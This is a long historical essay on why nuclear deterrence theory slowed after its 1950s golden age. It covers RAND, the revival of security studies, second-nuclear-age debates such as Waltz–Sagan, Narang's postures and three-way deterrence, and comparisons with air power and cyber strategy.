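The philosopher Nicholas Rescher attributes RAND's success between 1948 and 1958 to hiring exceptional young thinkers and letting them collaborate in a free-wheeling way. From 1961 some of the best went to work for McNamara. They included Hitch and Enthoven, as well as Rowen, who had co-written the bomber-base study. They gained influence over budgets and forces, but presumably had much less time for theory.

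The move also strained relations between RAND and the Air Force, which still provided most of RAND's money. Former RAND analysts were now helping McNamara turn down Air Force requests. Franklin Collbohm, the engineer who had run RAND from the start, announced in 1966 that he would leave at the end of the year. *Time* reported this as a retirement, but Chalmers Johnson says in *A Litany of Horrors* that Collbohm was forced out in the dispute between the Air Force and McNamara.

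Rowen succeeded Collbohm, under whom 95 percent of RAND's research effort had been military. Rowen said there was a great need for better analysis of public policy. RAND's trustees voted on 14 July 1966 to end its exclusively military focus, according to a summary of a historian's project on RAND in the research grant database Grantome. By 1972 RAND was a central source of research on social welfare.

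The worst damage to trust came in 1971, when Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Los Angeles Times' *Rand Rethinks Itself* recounts that Rowen resigned, many researchers left, and the Air Force stationed an officer at RAND to control classified documents. One researcher remembered doubts about whether the Air Force would renew its contract and whether RAND would survive.

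RAND survived and never gave up defence research. Defence still accounted for about 80 percent of its funding in the late 1980s, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. But by the 1970s RAND had become as much a bureaucratic contract research organisation as a think tank, according to *Should Strategic Studies Survive?* (Betts 1997). In 1951 Wohlstetter had been free to replace a routine question about bases with a better one. An analyst with a contract to fulfil probably has less room to do that.

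### Vietnam and the universities

Universities might have taken over from RAND, but the Vietnam War made that difficult. Walt thinks the war cast doubt on systems analysis and on the use of bargaining theory in international conflicts. It also made the study of military affairs unfashionable on many campuses. He considers this a mistake by the war's opponents, because the argument over Vietnam was about security questions, such as whether one communist victory would lead to others and whether American credibility was at stake. Without serious study, opponents could not effectively challenge the government's answers.

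The strategists could offer them little help. Baldwin quotes Colin Gray's judgement that the leading strategists knew "next to nothing" about "peasant nationalism in Southeast Asia". Betts writes that they had given most of their attention to the least likely kind of war and turned late to the most likely kind.

Their work on guerrilla war is also evidence about whether institutions or exhausted ideas slowed the field. By 1966 RAND teams had been in Vietnam for five years, so the field had money and access to a real war. But professional analysts mostly wrote case studies, and most theories of how to fight guerrillas came from people who had fought them. Nothing in this work became as widely useful as the idea of a second strike. Guerrilla wars had a lot of history, which complicated any theory about them. Betts explains that nuclear war had been easier to theorise about because it had almost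 no history and a few simple assumptions seemed to explain a lot.

This suggests that early RAND owed its success partly to its subject. The comparison is imperfect because many of the best theorists had gone to Washington by then, and those who studied Vietnam worked during the war.

Relations with the Soviet Union improved in the same years, which made deterrence seem less urgent. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 showed Americans that their way of life could be threatened without military force, and scholars of international relations turned to trade and economic interdependence. Betts finds that universities did little serious work on military affairs, apart from arms control, for about a decade after the late 1960s.

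### The missing successors

A field can recover from losing its leading figures if they have trained replacements. Walt says the first generation of strategists produced few doctoral students. Wohlstetter taught at the University of Chicago and Kaufmann at MIT, but their students were more likely to become consultants or officials than professors. A large second generation of scholars appeared only much later.

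This happened partly because the best work was done outside universities. RAND could hire economists and physicists whatever their department, but a student who wanted to become a professor needed a department to work in. Young scholars also had only about three academic journals in which they could publish serious work on security before 1976, and all of them gave much of their space to other subjects.

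The lack of students explains the length of the slump better than its beginning. Someone who started a doctorate in 1962 would not have been ready to make a major contribution until around 1970, so the shortage of students in the early 1960s hurt the field in the 1970s.

Secrecy also did more harm as time passed. It had been just as strict in the 1950s, but RAND's analysts had clearances. When the study of strategy moved to universities, most strategists could no longer see the classified data.

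### The revival

Walt dates the revival from the mid-1970s. After the Vietnam War ended, some younger scholars took up security studies to learn from it. The Ford Foundation paid for research centres at Harvard, MIT, Stanford, Cornell and UCLA. Two new journals, *International Security* (1976) and the *Journal of Strategic Studies* (1978), gave scholars somewhere to publish.

Data also became easier for the next generation to get. The Vietnam War had driven people away from the subject, but it and the Watergate scandal set off a campaign against government secrecy. By the mid-1970s the Congressional Budget Office and other public bodies were publishing reliable information on defence, and private institutes provided their own figures on weapons and forces.

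Between 1980 and 1990 the security section of the International Studies Association, the field's main professional body, grew from 316 members to 683, while the whole association grew from 1,892 to about 3,000. At the association's growth rate, the section would have reached about 500, so roughly half of its growth reflects a shift towards security studies. These figures start after the revival had begun, and membership doesn't measure whether the field was producing new ideas.

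The largest sums came later still, when the MacArthur Foundation set aside $65 million for research on peace and security between 1984 and 1992. Between 1985 and 1988 it supported more than 350 graduate students and 140 faculty members. Betts notes that MacArthur favoured nonmilitary subjects, so not all of this money went to the study of strategy. Walt thinks such grants sustained the revival but did not start it.

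Betts dates the recovery to the end of Jimmy Carter's presidency, around 1980, when the Cold War became tense again. He thinks academic interest in war generally rises and falls with the danger of war. If his date is right, fear was the main cause of the revival. Walt's date would instead mean that new centres and journals came first, while relations with Moscow were still fairly good. Both explanations may be partly right, because the centres and journals would have been ready when the fear returned. Walt calls the revival "over-determined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed.

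### New ideas or better evidence?

By 1985 the field had people, money, journals, data and an anxious public. If a shortage of these had been the only thing slowing it, one would expect another burst of core concepts like that of the 1950s. But Betts finds that the basic concepts, such as deterrence, stability and credibility, came from the first period of research, and that debate in the second was largely about "variations on old themes". The most original work in the second period was empirical.

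Historians used newly released documents to show that planners had never dropped counterforce from the war plan, whatever officials said in public. Research on intelligence failures grew quickly once governments released wartime secrets and Congress investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Roberta Wohlstetter had already shown how much a scholar could do with good records in her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor, which drew on thirty-nine volumes of congressional hearings.

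Many scholars also turned from studying nuclear weapons to studying conventional forces in Europe. Betts attributes this shift to the impasse in nuclear theory over how to protect allies. If NATO could stop a Soviet invasion without nuclear weapons, it would not have to threaten nuclear war. When they needed a theory, they adapted ideas from nuclear deterrence, such as the claim that some combinations of forces are more stable than others.

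People with new grants and free choice of subject left nuclear theory, which they would hardly have done if they had seen easy discoveries there. Their departure is fairly good evidence that the strategists of the 1950s had found most of what could be learned by deduction. It doesn't show that the subject itself was exhausted, because researchers in the revival made important findings wherever they had new evidence.

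But the revival differed from early RAND. Its scholars worked mainly in political science departments, and by the 1970s hardly any economists were left in the academic study of military affairs. Perhaps new concepts failed to appear because nobody brought the successors of Schelling, Wohlstetter and Brodie together in one place. The revival doesn't rule this out, and is mostly evidence against the simpler claim that the field needed only more money and more people.

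### Did professional scholarship cause the decline?

The political scientist Michael Desch blames universities in *Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019). In a briefing published by NSI (2019), he argued that as a discipline becomes more professional, its members divide the work into ever smaller pieces, while most policy questions stay broad. They come to identify science with mathematics and universal models, which limits the questions they can ask, and they rate basic research above applied research. Desch argues that scholars still manage to be useful in wartime, but that in peacetime universities reward a narrow kind of rigour that excludes usefulness.

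Desch extends the criticism to the golden age. *The Scientific Strategists Follow the Economists to an Intellectual Dead End*, a chapter of his book, argues that the strategists got stuck because they put logical rigour and sophisticated methods ahead of practical policy problems. He agrees with Walt that they reached a dead end but gives a different reason. Brodie would have sympathised, since he complained when he left RAND for UCLA in 1966 of the "astonishing lack of political sense" among economists who had become eminent strategists.

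The charge doesn't fit the best early work. The bomber-base study used sophisticated methods because it needed them to answer a practical question from the Air Force. In the *Book Review Roundtable* introduced by Jackson, Peter Dombrowski of the Naval War College says that Schelling was as rigorous as he was relevant, and that Desch never convincingly traces Schelling's failures to his methods. In the same discussion, the political scientist Bridget Coggins points out that Wohlstetter was not an academic until Chicago hired him in 1964. That makes him a poor example of a time when academics were more useful.

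The timing is also a problem for Desch's argument, because universities were unfriendly to strategists before and during the golden age. In the 1940s Dartmouth's political scientists told Brodie that his work belonged in a "department of foreign relations or some such thing". The National Interest's *Are Academics Pursuing a Cult of the Irrelevant?* adds that in 1951 Yale's president shut down the institute Brodie had moved to, because he didn't want the university to be a "service station". This hostility explains why RAND mattered so much and why strategists had no good alternative when RAND changed, but it doesn't explain why they ran out of new ideas in the 1960s.

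Desch is also mainly explaining why the field lost influence on policy, and a field can lose influence while still making discoveries. The commitment problem, one of the few later ideas as important as those of the 1950s, came from the kind of abstract modelling he distrusts. In 1991, four years before Fearon's paper appeared, Walt called the recent contribution of such models to national security questions disappointing.

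### Was there a golden age to lose?

Baldwin and Kolodziej doubt the account of the field's decline that both explanations rely on. Baldwin argues that the field began to narrow in 1955 and declined a decade later, partly because it had become too narrow to help anyone understand Vietnam. Its members had also grown so close to the government that others no longer saw them as independent. Meanwhile, peace research, a separate academic field that studies the causes of war and how to prevent it, was growing. People were still interested in war, but many no longer called their subject security studies.

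Baldwin was no more impressed by the revival. He thought it looked much like the field of the late 1950s, still mainly concerned with military answers to military threats. Kolodziej argues that Walt's golden age and renaissance are simply two phases of the Cold War. He thinks Walt's definition of the field lets policymakers decide which questions matter and leaves scholars to work out whether a given use of force would succeed.

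These are good reasons not to treat the history of nuclear strategy as the history of all thought about security. Deterrence theory still slowed, even on the narrow questions the strategists chose. But "exhausted" here means only that a small group working for one government had used up the questions that interested that government, with the methods it favoured. Many other questions were still open in 1965, including what would reassure allies and whether leaders could control their own nuclear forces in a war.

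### What the timing shows

Buzan and Hansen, in *The Evolution of International Security Studies*, name five forces that drive the field: great power politics, technology, events, academic debates and institutions. Nearly all of them changed between 1961 and 1975, so no single comparison can isolate the effect of one. But a cause that arose after 1961 cannot have started the slowdown, because strategists had already introduced most of the core concepts of deterrence theory by then.

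| Possible cause | When it began to matter | Early enough to start the slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| The easiest problems were solved | About 1961 | Yes |
| Strategists left for the Pentagon | 1961 | Yes |
| Vietnam made the subject unpopular | After 1965 | No |
| RAND changed its leader and its focus | 1966–67 | No |
| Better relations with Moscow | About 1970 | No |
| Too few new scholars | About 1970 | No |
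| The Pentagon Papers | 1971 | No |

The slowdown's start date of 1961 is less certain than the table suggests. Strategists introduced about five core concepts in the eight years from 1954 to 1961. If new ones had kept arriving at random at that rate, the chance of none in the next four years would have been about 8 percent. If Snyder's 1965 argument about small wars counts as a core concept, the chance of no more than one is about 29 percent. So the slowdown may have begun around 1965, when Vietnam could have contributed. Luck cannot explain the shortage of new concepts in the following decades, since the earlier rate would have produced about 25 in forty years and the field produced perhaps two.

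Theorists' departures for Washington are the hardest institutional cause to separate from exhausted ideas, because the two began at the same time and each could have caused the other. A theorist who thought the main problems were solved had a good reason to go and apply the answers. But Schelling stayed at Harvard and kept writing about strategy, and *Arms and Influence* (1966) mostly develops ideas he had published by 1960. Although one case proves little, this is what we would expect if the ideas were running out.

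Exhausted ideas probably explain most of the shortage of new concepts about deterrence, while institutional troubles explain why other work took so long. For example, outside scholars didn't have the people and data to study the American command system until the late 1970s, so that research was delayed until then.

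## Did the second nuclear age produce new theory?

Deterrence theory grew out of a rivalry between two rich states an ocean apart. After 1991 strategists had to think about poorer states that shared borders, so they could test how much of the theory depended on that first rivalry. Many writers call this period the second nuclear age, a term that two 1999 books helped to establish. Gray (1999), in *The Second Nuclear Age*, argued that nuclear relations had become less predictable since 1989 and more likely to fail. Paul Bracken, who had earlier studied the American command system, wrote about Asia in *Fire in the East*. According to The Strategist's *Re-envisioning the second nuclear age* (2015), Bracken described nationalist governments that ran down their conventional forces to pay for nuclear ones, had shaky command systems and found it hard to bargain with the West.

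Weak command systems are a doubtful part of the definition. In FPRI's *The Structure of the Second Nuclear Age* (2003), a paper for an American think tank, Bracken himself wrote that such weakness did not distinguish the two periods, because the superpowers had the same trouble. He gave more weight to the number of players and to latecomers' ability to look up methods the superpowers had to invent. In FPRI's *The Bomb Returns for a Second Act* (2012), he complained that people still used terms from the 1950s, such as first strike and counterforce, as if they needed no clarification in the new conditions.

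### Do more nuclear states make war less likely?

The main debate about new nuclear states began before the Cold War ended. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that a slow spread of the bomb might make the world more peaceful. He reasoned that any leader would be careful because nuclear war is so obviously ruinous ("Why fight if you can't win much and might lose everything?"), and that a few weapons are enough to deter an attacker. He also found it odd that people expected new nuclear states to fight nuclear wars with one another when the old ones never had.

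Scott Sagan replied in 1994 that leaders may want to be careful, but the armed forces that handle the weapons have their own habits and interests. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, notes that the two sides agree that deterrence requires no preventive war while a rival is still building its arsenal, weapons that can survive an attack, and no accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz thought states would meet these conditions because they had every reason to. Sagan (2003), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book he wrote with Waltz, took most of his evidence from the United States, which he considered a hard test for his theory because civilian control over the armed forces is unusually firm there.

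American officers pressed for preventive war. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, warned the Joint Chiefs that it would be suicidal to wait for the Soviet Union to build a large arsenal. In 1954 Eisenhower asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and disaster from the Elbe to Vladivostok. Navy leaders at first did not want missile submarines because they feared missiles would take money from their traditional programmes. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no reliable second-strike capability until the early 1980s, even though it fought border clashes with the Soviet Union in 1969. Sagan blames the delay partly on missile officers who kept asking for more missiles and did little to protect the ones they had.

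His most alarming evidence is on accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a radar operator loaded a test tape, and the North American air defence command heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi commanders had orders to fire chemical and biological weapons at Israel if they believed a nuclear weapon had hit Baghdad. That January an American air raid blew up an ammunition bunker near Basra, causing an explosion so large that Soviet and Israeli officials asked Washington about it.

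None of these incidents led to nuclear war, so Waltz could count them all as successes. Knopf doubts that the record could settle the matter unless several nuclear wars took place. He adds that the theory with the better record may still be a bad guide to policy. If a nuclear rivalry had a 99.5 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war in any given year, Waltz's prediction would be right almost every year, but the chance of at least one war in fifty years would be 22 percent. With four such rivalries, it would be 63 percent.

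Waltz thought preventive attacks on young nuclear programmes unlikely, because the victim could start again. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Civilian leaders ordered all these attacks, so Sagan's theory of military bias doesn't explain them well either.

### Which nuclear postures deter an attack?

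Much of this debate considered only whether a state had the bomb. Vipin Narang, a political scientist then at MIT, called this an "existential bias" in *What Does it Take to Deter?* (2013) and asked what states plan to do with their weapons. He developed the idea in a 2014 book, where he found three postures among the six regional powers that had built independent nuclear forces: China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa.

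A state with a catalytic posture uses its nuclear weapons to get a powerful ally to intervene. It might signal that it is preparing a bomb so that the United States rushes to help before the crisis gets worse. A state with an assured retaliation posture promises to answer a nuclear attack in kind. A state with an asymmetric escalation posture threatens to use nuclear weapons first, against an invading conventional army.

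In *Roundtable, Volume VII, No. 17*, McAllister, Coe and colleagues (2015) set out how Narang explains a state's choice of nuclear posture. A state that can rely on a patron chooses the catalytic posture, which is cheap. A state with no patron and a stronger neighbouring enemy needs asymmetric escalation. If a state has neither a patron nor such an enemy, its choice depends on whether its political leaders trust their officers. Asymmetric escalation threatens early use, which means giving officers more control over the weapons, so leaders who distrust their officers choose assured retaliation, while those who trust them choose asymmetric escalation if they can afford it.

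| Country and period | Reliable patron? | Stronger enemy nearby? | Leaders trust officers? | Actual posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1966–90 | Yes | – | – | Catalytic |
| Pakistan, late 1980s | Yes | – | – | Catalytic |
| South Africa | Its leaders thought so | – | – | Catalytic |
| Pakistan, since the 1990s | No | Yes | – | Asymmetric escalation |
| France, to 1990 | No | Yes | – | Asymmetric escalation |
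| France, since 1991 | No | No | Yes | Asymmetric escalation |
| India | No | No | No | Assured retaliation |
| China | No | No | No | Assured retaliation |
| Israel, since 1991 | No | No | Yes | Assured retaliation |

The theory fits every case except Israel since 1991, where it predicts asymmetric escalation. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Alexandre Debs pointed out that a simpler theory does about as well. In that theory, states without a patron choose asymmetric escalation only when they face a stronger enemy, and leaders' trust in their officers plays no part. This fits Israel but not modern France. Narang answered that the simpler theory is right for the wrong reasons, since India and China chose assured retaliation to keep tight political control. Each theory gets one of the nine cases wrong, so those cases can't show which theory is better. But the theories make different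 predictions about what would happen if Indian or Chinese leaders came to trust their officers more, so a future case might.

Narang then tested which postures prevent conventional attacks. Using a standard dataset with over a million pairs of states, he estimated how a state's posture affected the chance that another state would start a dispute with it at each level of violence, controlling for the balance of conventional strength. Asymmetric escalation reduced attacks at every level, while the catalytic and assured retaliation postures had little effect. If that is right, many theorists were wrong to assume that a secure second strike deters conventional war by itself.

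Coe objected that a dangerous neighbourhood affects both the posture a state chooses and how often others attack it. Narang replied that this makes his main result stronger. Suppose threatened states normally suffer attacks in 30 percent of years and safe states in 10 percent. If asymmetric escalation cuts the threatened states' figure to 8 percent, comparing them with safe states shows a gain of only two percentage points, although the true gain is 22. But the same reasoning weakens his result on the catalytic posture, because Israel and Pakistan also had dangerous neighbours, which could hide some real benefit. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer, thought the posture had worked anyway, because the United States resupplied Israel in 1973 and India never invaded Pakistan.

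Narang's studies of individual crises are easier to interpret than the statistics. Fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons was an important reason India responded cautiously when Pakistani troops crossed into Kargil in 1999, and again after terrorist attacks in 2001 and 2008. But Narang found that this protection let Pakistan challenge India more aggressively, which made crises more frequent and more intense. More recently India has been less cautious. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, it fired missiles into Pakistan's heartland and then at several air bases. India did not send in its army, so Pakistan's posture may still deter an invasion, but it doesn't deter every attack.

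Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, tested Snyder's stability–instability paradox and found that moving from an unstable to a stable nuclear balance is associated with a 950 percent rise in the chance of a militarised dispute. If an unstable pair of nuclear states had a 2 percent chance of a dispute in a given year, a stable pair would have a 21 percent chance. This strongly supports an argument Snyder made by deduction, although few pairs of nuclear states exist, and two rivalries, the American–Soviet and the Indian–Pakistani, dominate the research.

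### Do opponents reason alike?

Keith Payne, who had argued alongside Gray in 1980 that the United States could win a nuclear war, attacked a different assumption in *Deterrence in the Second Nuclear Age* (1996). He thought Cold War theorists had confused being rational with being reasonable. A rational leader chooses means that suit his ends, but his ends may look bizarre to an American analyst. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged Nikita Khrushchev to launch a nuclear attack if the United States invaded Cuba, and he later said he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. The condition p × D > G + W still applies to such a leader, but an analyst who estimates D and W from his own values will get the wrong answer.

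Payne wanted the government to study each opponent's leaders closely and to build missile defences in case deterrence failed. The Pentagon adopted the first idea in 2006 under the name "tailored deterrence". The advice is sensible but hard to follow, because outsiders rarely know what a secretive leader values. Payne and Gray had nevertheless been confident in 1980 that they knew what Soviet leaders valued most. Payne changed the inputs to the old model but gave little reason to reject it.

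Research on deterrence across nuclear, cyber and space weapons added a harder problem. In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017), the political scientists Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay considered a country that has secretly hacked its rival's nuclear command system. A government can show off a missile submarine without losing it, but if it reveals the hack, the rival will repair the system. So it keeps quiet, and the rival enters a crisis believing its deterrent works. Both sides stand firm because each thinks it has the advantage. Fearon had already explained how hidden information can cause wars. Gartzke and Lindsay showed why a government may be unable to reveal that information even when revealing it would prevent a war.

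Satellites create a similar danger. Some American satellites warn of nuclear attack and also track conventional missiles, so an enemy might attack them just to win a conventional war. The United States could mistake that for the start of a nuclear strike, and in 2018 it said it might use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on its warning systems. The physicist James Acton calls this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems "entanglement".

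### Nuclear threats over Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 brought nuclear threats back into a major European war. Putin warned outsiders on the first day that interference would bring consequences they had never seen in their history, and three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on a special alert. That September, as his army retreated, he said he was not bluffing. According to *War* (2024), by the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon at 50 percent if Ukraine surrounded the Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew in November, and Russia did not use a nuclear weapon.

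Russia's nuclear threats probably deterred some kinds of Western help for Ukraine but not others. NATO countries sent no combat troops and refused to enforce a no-fly zone. But the United States supplied guided rockets in 2022, promised tanks in early 2023, sent longer-range missiles later that year, and let Ukraine fire them into Russia in November 2024. Each step was too small to justify a nuclear war. Schelling had described this way of wearing down another country's commitments in 1966, comparing it to a child who is told to stay out of the water and wades in a little at a time.

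Ukraine was even harder to deter. It invaded Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, and in June 2025 its drones struck bombers at bases deep inside Russia. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force, and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This fits Jervis's reading of the 1970s case studies, that how much each side has at stake matters more than how firmly it has committed itself.

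The war has also renewed an argument about how to read Snyder's paradox. Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the 'stability–instability paradox' in AI-enabled warfare*, distinguishes two versions. In the "red-line" version, states feel free to fight small wars because they trust nuclear weapons to stop the fighting from spreading. In the "brinkmanship" version, they fight or make threats because the fighting might spread, hoping this risk will make the other side back down first. Putin seems to have relied on both, invading under the protection of Russia's nuclear weapons and then using the risk of escalation to hold back Ukraine's supporters. Johnson thinks the first version makes leaders overconfident. He illustrates this with fictional crises over Taiwan in which fast, AI-enabled weapons lead to a nuclear exchange nobody intended.

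### Why three are harder to balance than two

China had kept a small arsenal for decades. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and expected it to have over 1,000 by 2030. In 2021 outside researchers using commercial satellite photographs found about 300 new missile silos in China's northern deserts. For the first time, the United States expected to face two opponents with large nuclear forces.

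Suppose a country needs 200 surviving warheads to deter each opponent. Every warhead sits in its own silo, each attacking warhead has an even chance of destroying one silo, and all the countries have the same number of warheads.

| Situation | Share that survives | Survivors needed | Warheads each country needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two countries | 50% | 200 | 400 |
| Three countries, one attacks while another waits | 50% | 400 | 800 |
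| Three countries, two attack together | 25% | 400 | 1,600 |
| Three countries, all warheads on hidden submarines | 100% | 400 | 400 |

Adding a third country doubles the force each one needs, even if no two cooperate, because a country that is attacked must keep some of its force in reserve against the third. If two might attack together, the force each needs quadruples. Equal forces also stop being a natural place to settle, because three countries cannot each match the other two combined, as the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich pointed out in 2022.

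A third nuclear power also changes what it means when one side holds its fire. FPRI describes the "truel", a duel with three participants, which Martin Shubik used to show how complicated such contests become. Holding fire is reassuring in a duel between two nuclear powers, but in a truel, the side that does so may be hoping that the other two will destroy each other.

In October 2023 a bipartisan commission set up by Congress concluded that the United States needed a larger nuclear force, a different mix of weapons, or both. A week earlier, Charles Glaser, Acton and Steve Fetter had argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the existing force could deter Russia and China together. The last row of the table supports their argument, since the United States keeps more than half of its deployed warheads on submarines. Russia and China would also need great trust in each other to plan a joint attack,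 because either might hold back and let the other suffer the retaliation.

The commission's case is stronger if the United States also wants to limit damage to itself by destroying enemy missiles before they are launched. Aiming two warheads at each of China's new silos would take about 600 warheads, or nearly 40 percent of the 1,550 that New START allowed before it expired. Waltz had written that "nuclear forces do not add up", meaning that weaker states could not tilt the balance by combining theirs. He was largely right about destroying cities, because a country that has lost its cities has little more to lose. But a country that wants to destroy its enemies' silos needs enough warheads for all of them, so in that case the enemies' forces do add up. The two-peer problem is therefore mostly the old argument over counterforce, with a second set of targets.

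### A third nuclear age?

Some writers think these changes amount to another period. Andrew Futter and Benjamin Zala argued in 2021 that a third nuclear age was beginning, mainly because conventional missiles, missile defences and cyber weapons could now threaten nuclear forces. Tony Radakin, then the head of Britain's armed forces, used the same phrase in December 2024, with Russia, China, Iran and North Korea in mind. Narang, by then at the Pentagon, also spoke that year of a new nuclear age. In 2015 The Strategist had already described the return of great-power rivalry but called it a third version of the second age, so some of the disagreement is only about labels.

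Writers disagree, though, about how useful the old theory still is. Arms Control Wonk's *Nuclear Postures* (2015) praised Narang's book and judged that most Cold War writing on deterrence did not carry over well. An essay in the Claremont Review of Books from about the same time criticised much of that writing for ignoring history and politics, but recommended going back to it because it had identified questions that still matter, such as whether a country can protect its allies with nuclear threats and whether a nuclear war can stay limited. Strategists never settled these questions, so there is no reason to drop them just because they are old.

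The period since 1991 produced perhaps two core concepts, meaning new ideas that later analysts need to state their problem, and neither was entirely new. One is the catalytic posture. Kahn had written in 1960 about "catalytic" wars, in which a third country draws the superpowers into fighting each other, but Narang showed that states had built whole strategies around drawing in a friend. It is hard to describe what Israel and South Africa were doing without this concept. The other is latent deterrence. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* examines when a country can gain influence just by being able to build a bomb. Such a country may also be attacked for that ability, as Iran was.

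Most of the rest applies older ideas to new cases. Assured retaliation is a second-strike strategy, and NATO had relied on asymmetric escalation for much of the Cold War. Game theorists were already familiar with even three-way duels in the 1950s. The second nuclear age produced more new evidence than new theory. The golden-age strategists had only one nuclear rivalry to study, so they could not tell which of its features were peculiar to the United States and the Soviet Union. Comparing more countries showed that huge arsenals were the exception, and that a secure second strike often fails to prevent smaller wars.

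## Have air power and cyber strategy followed the same course?

The slowdown in nuclear strategy may have been peculiar to that field. Air power theory came just before it, and cyber strategy came after. Theorists in both fields tried to work out how a new technology would change war, and the tests of concepts, agreement and policy apply to both.

### The bomber will always get through

Air power theorists worked quickly. Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, published *The Command of the Air* in 1921, only ten years after an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane. Douhet argued that nothing could stop bombers once they were in the air. He concluded that a country should destroy its enemy's aircraft on the ground, then bomb the enemy's cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas until the population demanded peace. Hugh Trenchard, who ran Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) for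 most of the 1920s, also expected bombing to break morale. In 1919 he had estimated, without real data, that its effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect.

The US Air Corps Tactical School, which trained American air officers, preferred a different target. By the mid-1930s its instructors taught that a modern economy is a web that would collapse if bombers destroyed a few important parts, such as the electric power system. The bombers would fly high, in daylight and without fighter escorts.

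Theorists had their main concepts by about 1935, less than twenty years after the first large aeroplane raids on London. They disagreed about whether to target morale or industry, but nearly all expected bombers to reach their targets. The British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through".

British planners had little evidence about the effects of bombing. In the First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and killed or injured about 4,800 people, or 16 per ton. A few daylight raids on London had caused many more casualties per ton, and in 1924 the Air Staff settled on an estimate of 50. In 1937 officials expected a sixty-day German attack to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. At 50 casualties per ton, that implies 600 tons of bombs a day. German bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians during the entire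 Second World War.

A few people disagreed with the theory at the time, including Claire Chennault, who taught fighter tactics at the Tactical School. He argued that fighters could intercept bombers if ground observers reported the bombers' positions. He lost the argument and retired in 1937. The air forces had a strong interest in the outcome, because an air force that could win a war by itself had a good claim to independence from the army. Britain's army and navy wanted to break up the RAF in the 1920s, and American airmen were still part of the US Army.

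### What the war showed

The theory failed its first serious test within four months. On 18 December 1939 German fighters shot down 12 of 22 British bombers near Heligoland, and the RAF soon switched to bombing at night, when its crews had trouble finding their targets. In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, studied photographs from a hundred night raids. He found that of the crews who thought they had attacked their target, only one in three had come within five miles of it.

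American planners still kept to the theory. That same month, four former Tactical School instructors wrote the plan for an air war against Germany. They listed 154 targets and thought six months of bombing might make an invasion unnecessary. On 14 October 1943 the Americans sent 291 bombers to attack ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt and lost 60. At a loss of one in five per mission, only about four crews in a thousand would have survived a tour of 25 missions. The Americans stopped sending bombers deep into Germany until they had fighters that could escort them.

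After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey sent teams into German factories and archives. They found that German arms production had peaked in mid-1944, at about three times its level of early 1942. Bombing had lowered morale, but people had kept working. The raids on ball bearings had no measurable effect on essential war production. Attacks on oil did far more damage, cutting synthetic plants' output of aviation fuel from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September. The Tactical School had also wanted to bomb power stations, which the Allies rarely tried. The investigators thought such attacks would have worked well. The school's idea of an industrial web was therefore partly right, but its belief that bombers didn't need escorts was wrong.

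Air power theory would have looked finished in 1938, although its experts had agreed on an error that no one yet had the evidence to expose. Its concepts were in place, and its experts agreed more closely than nuclear strategists ever did, at least inside the British and American air forces. Britain made better policy by departing from the theory. From the end of 1937 its government put more of its money into fighters, partly because they were cheaper, and those fighters, with the help of radar, won the Battle of Britain in 1940.

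The argument continued despite this evidence. The survey also called Allied air power decisive in western Europe, and airmen quoted that conclusion for years. In "The Heritage of Douhet" (1952), Brodie argued that Douhet had been wrong about the Second World War but that nuclear weapons had made his ideas much more relevant. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compared more than thirty air campaigns and found that bombing seldom works by punishing civilians and works better by denying the enemy's army a chance of success. Snyder had drawn this distinction between punishment and denial in 1959.

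### Cyber strategy borrows deterrence

In *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*, the political scientist and former Pentagon official Joseph Nye (2011) compared cyber conflict studies with early nuclear strategy, and judged the cyber field "chronologically equivalent to 1960 but conceptually more equivalent to 1950". He thought the spread of the World Wide Web, like the hydrogen bomb, had created a vulnerability so large that earlier plans no longer covered it.

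Nye described nuclear learning as slow, halting and incomplete. Washington and Moscow separately came to understand the danger of nuclear war, accidents and proliferation, and signed their first formal arms control agreements only in the 1960s. Nye's account usefully corrects the idea that strategists finished the work in twenty years, because he asked when governments had learned something rather than when a theorist first wrote it down.

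Nye expected cyber strategists to have more evidence about attacks and defences than nuclear strategists had, because hackers, criminals and spies attack computers every day, while nobody has fought a nuclear war. But nobody had seen a cyber war either, by which he meant hostile acts with effects comparable to major physical violence.

If cyber strategy had kept pace with nuclear strategy from 2011, it would now be at the equivalent of 1965, the end of the golden age. Early American cyber strategy borrowed from nuclear strategy. The United States placed its new Cyber Command under Strategic Command, which controls nuclear forces, as The Cipher Brief notes, and in 2011 it adopted a cyber strategy based on deterrence and restraint. Meanwhile, hackers stole millions of records from the government's personnel office and destroyed computers at Sony Pictures. According to C4ISRNET's *Two years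 in, how has a new strategy changed cyber operations?* (2019), a senator said that the Pentagon had gone five years without an offensive cyber operation.

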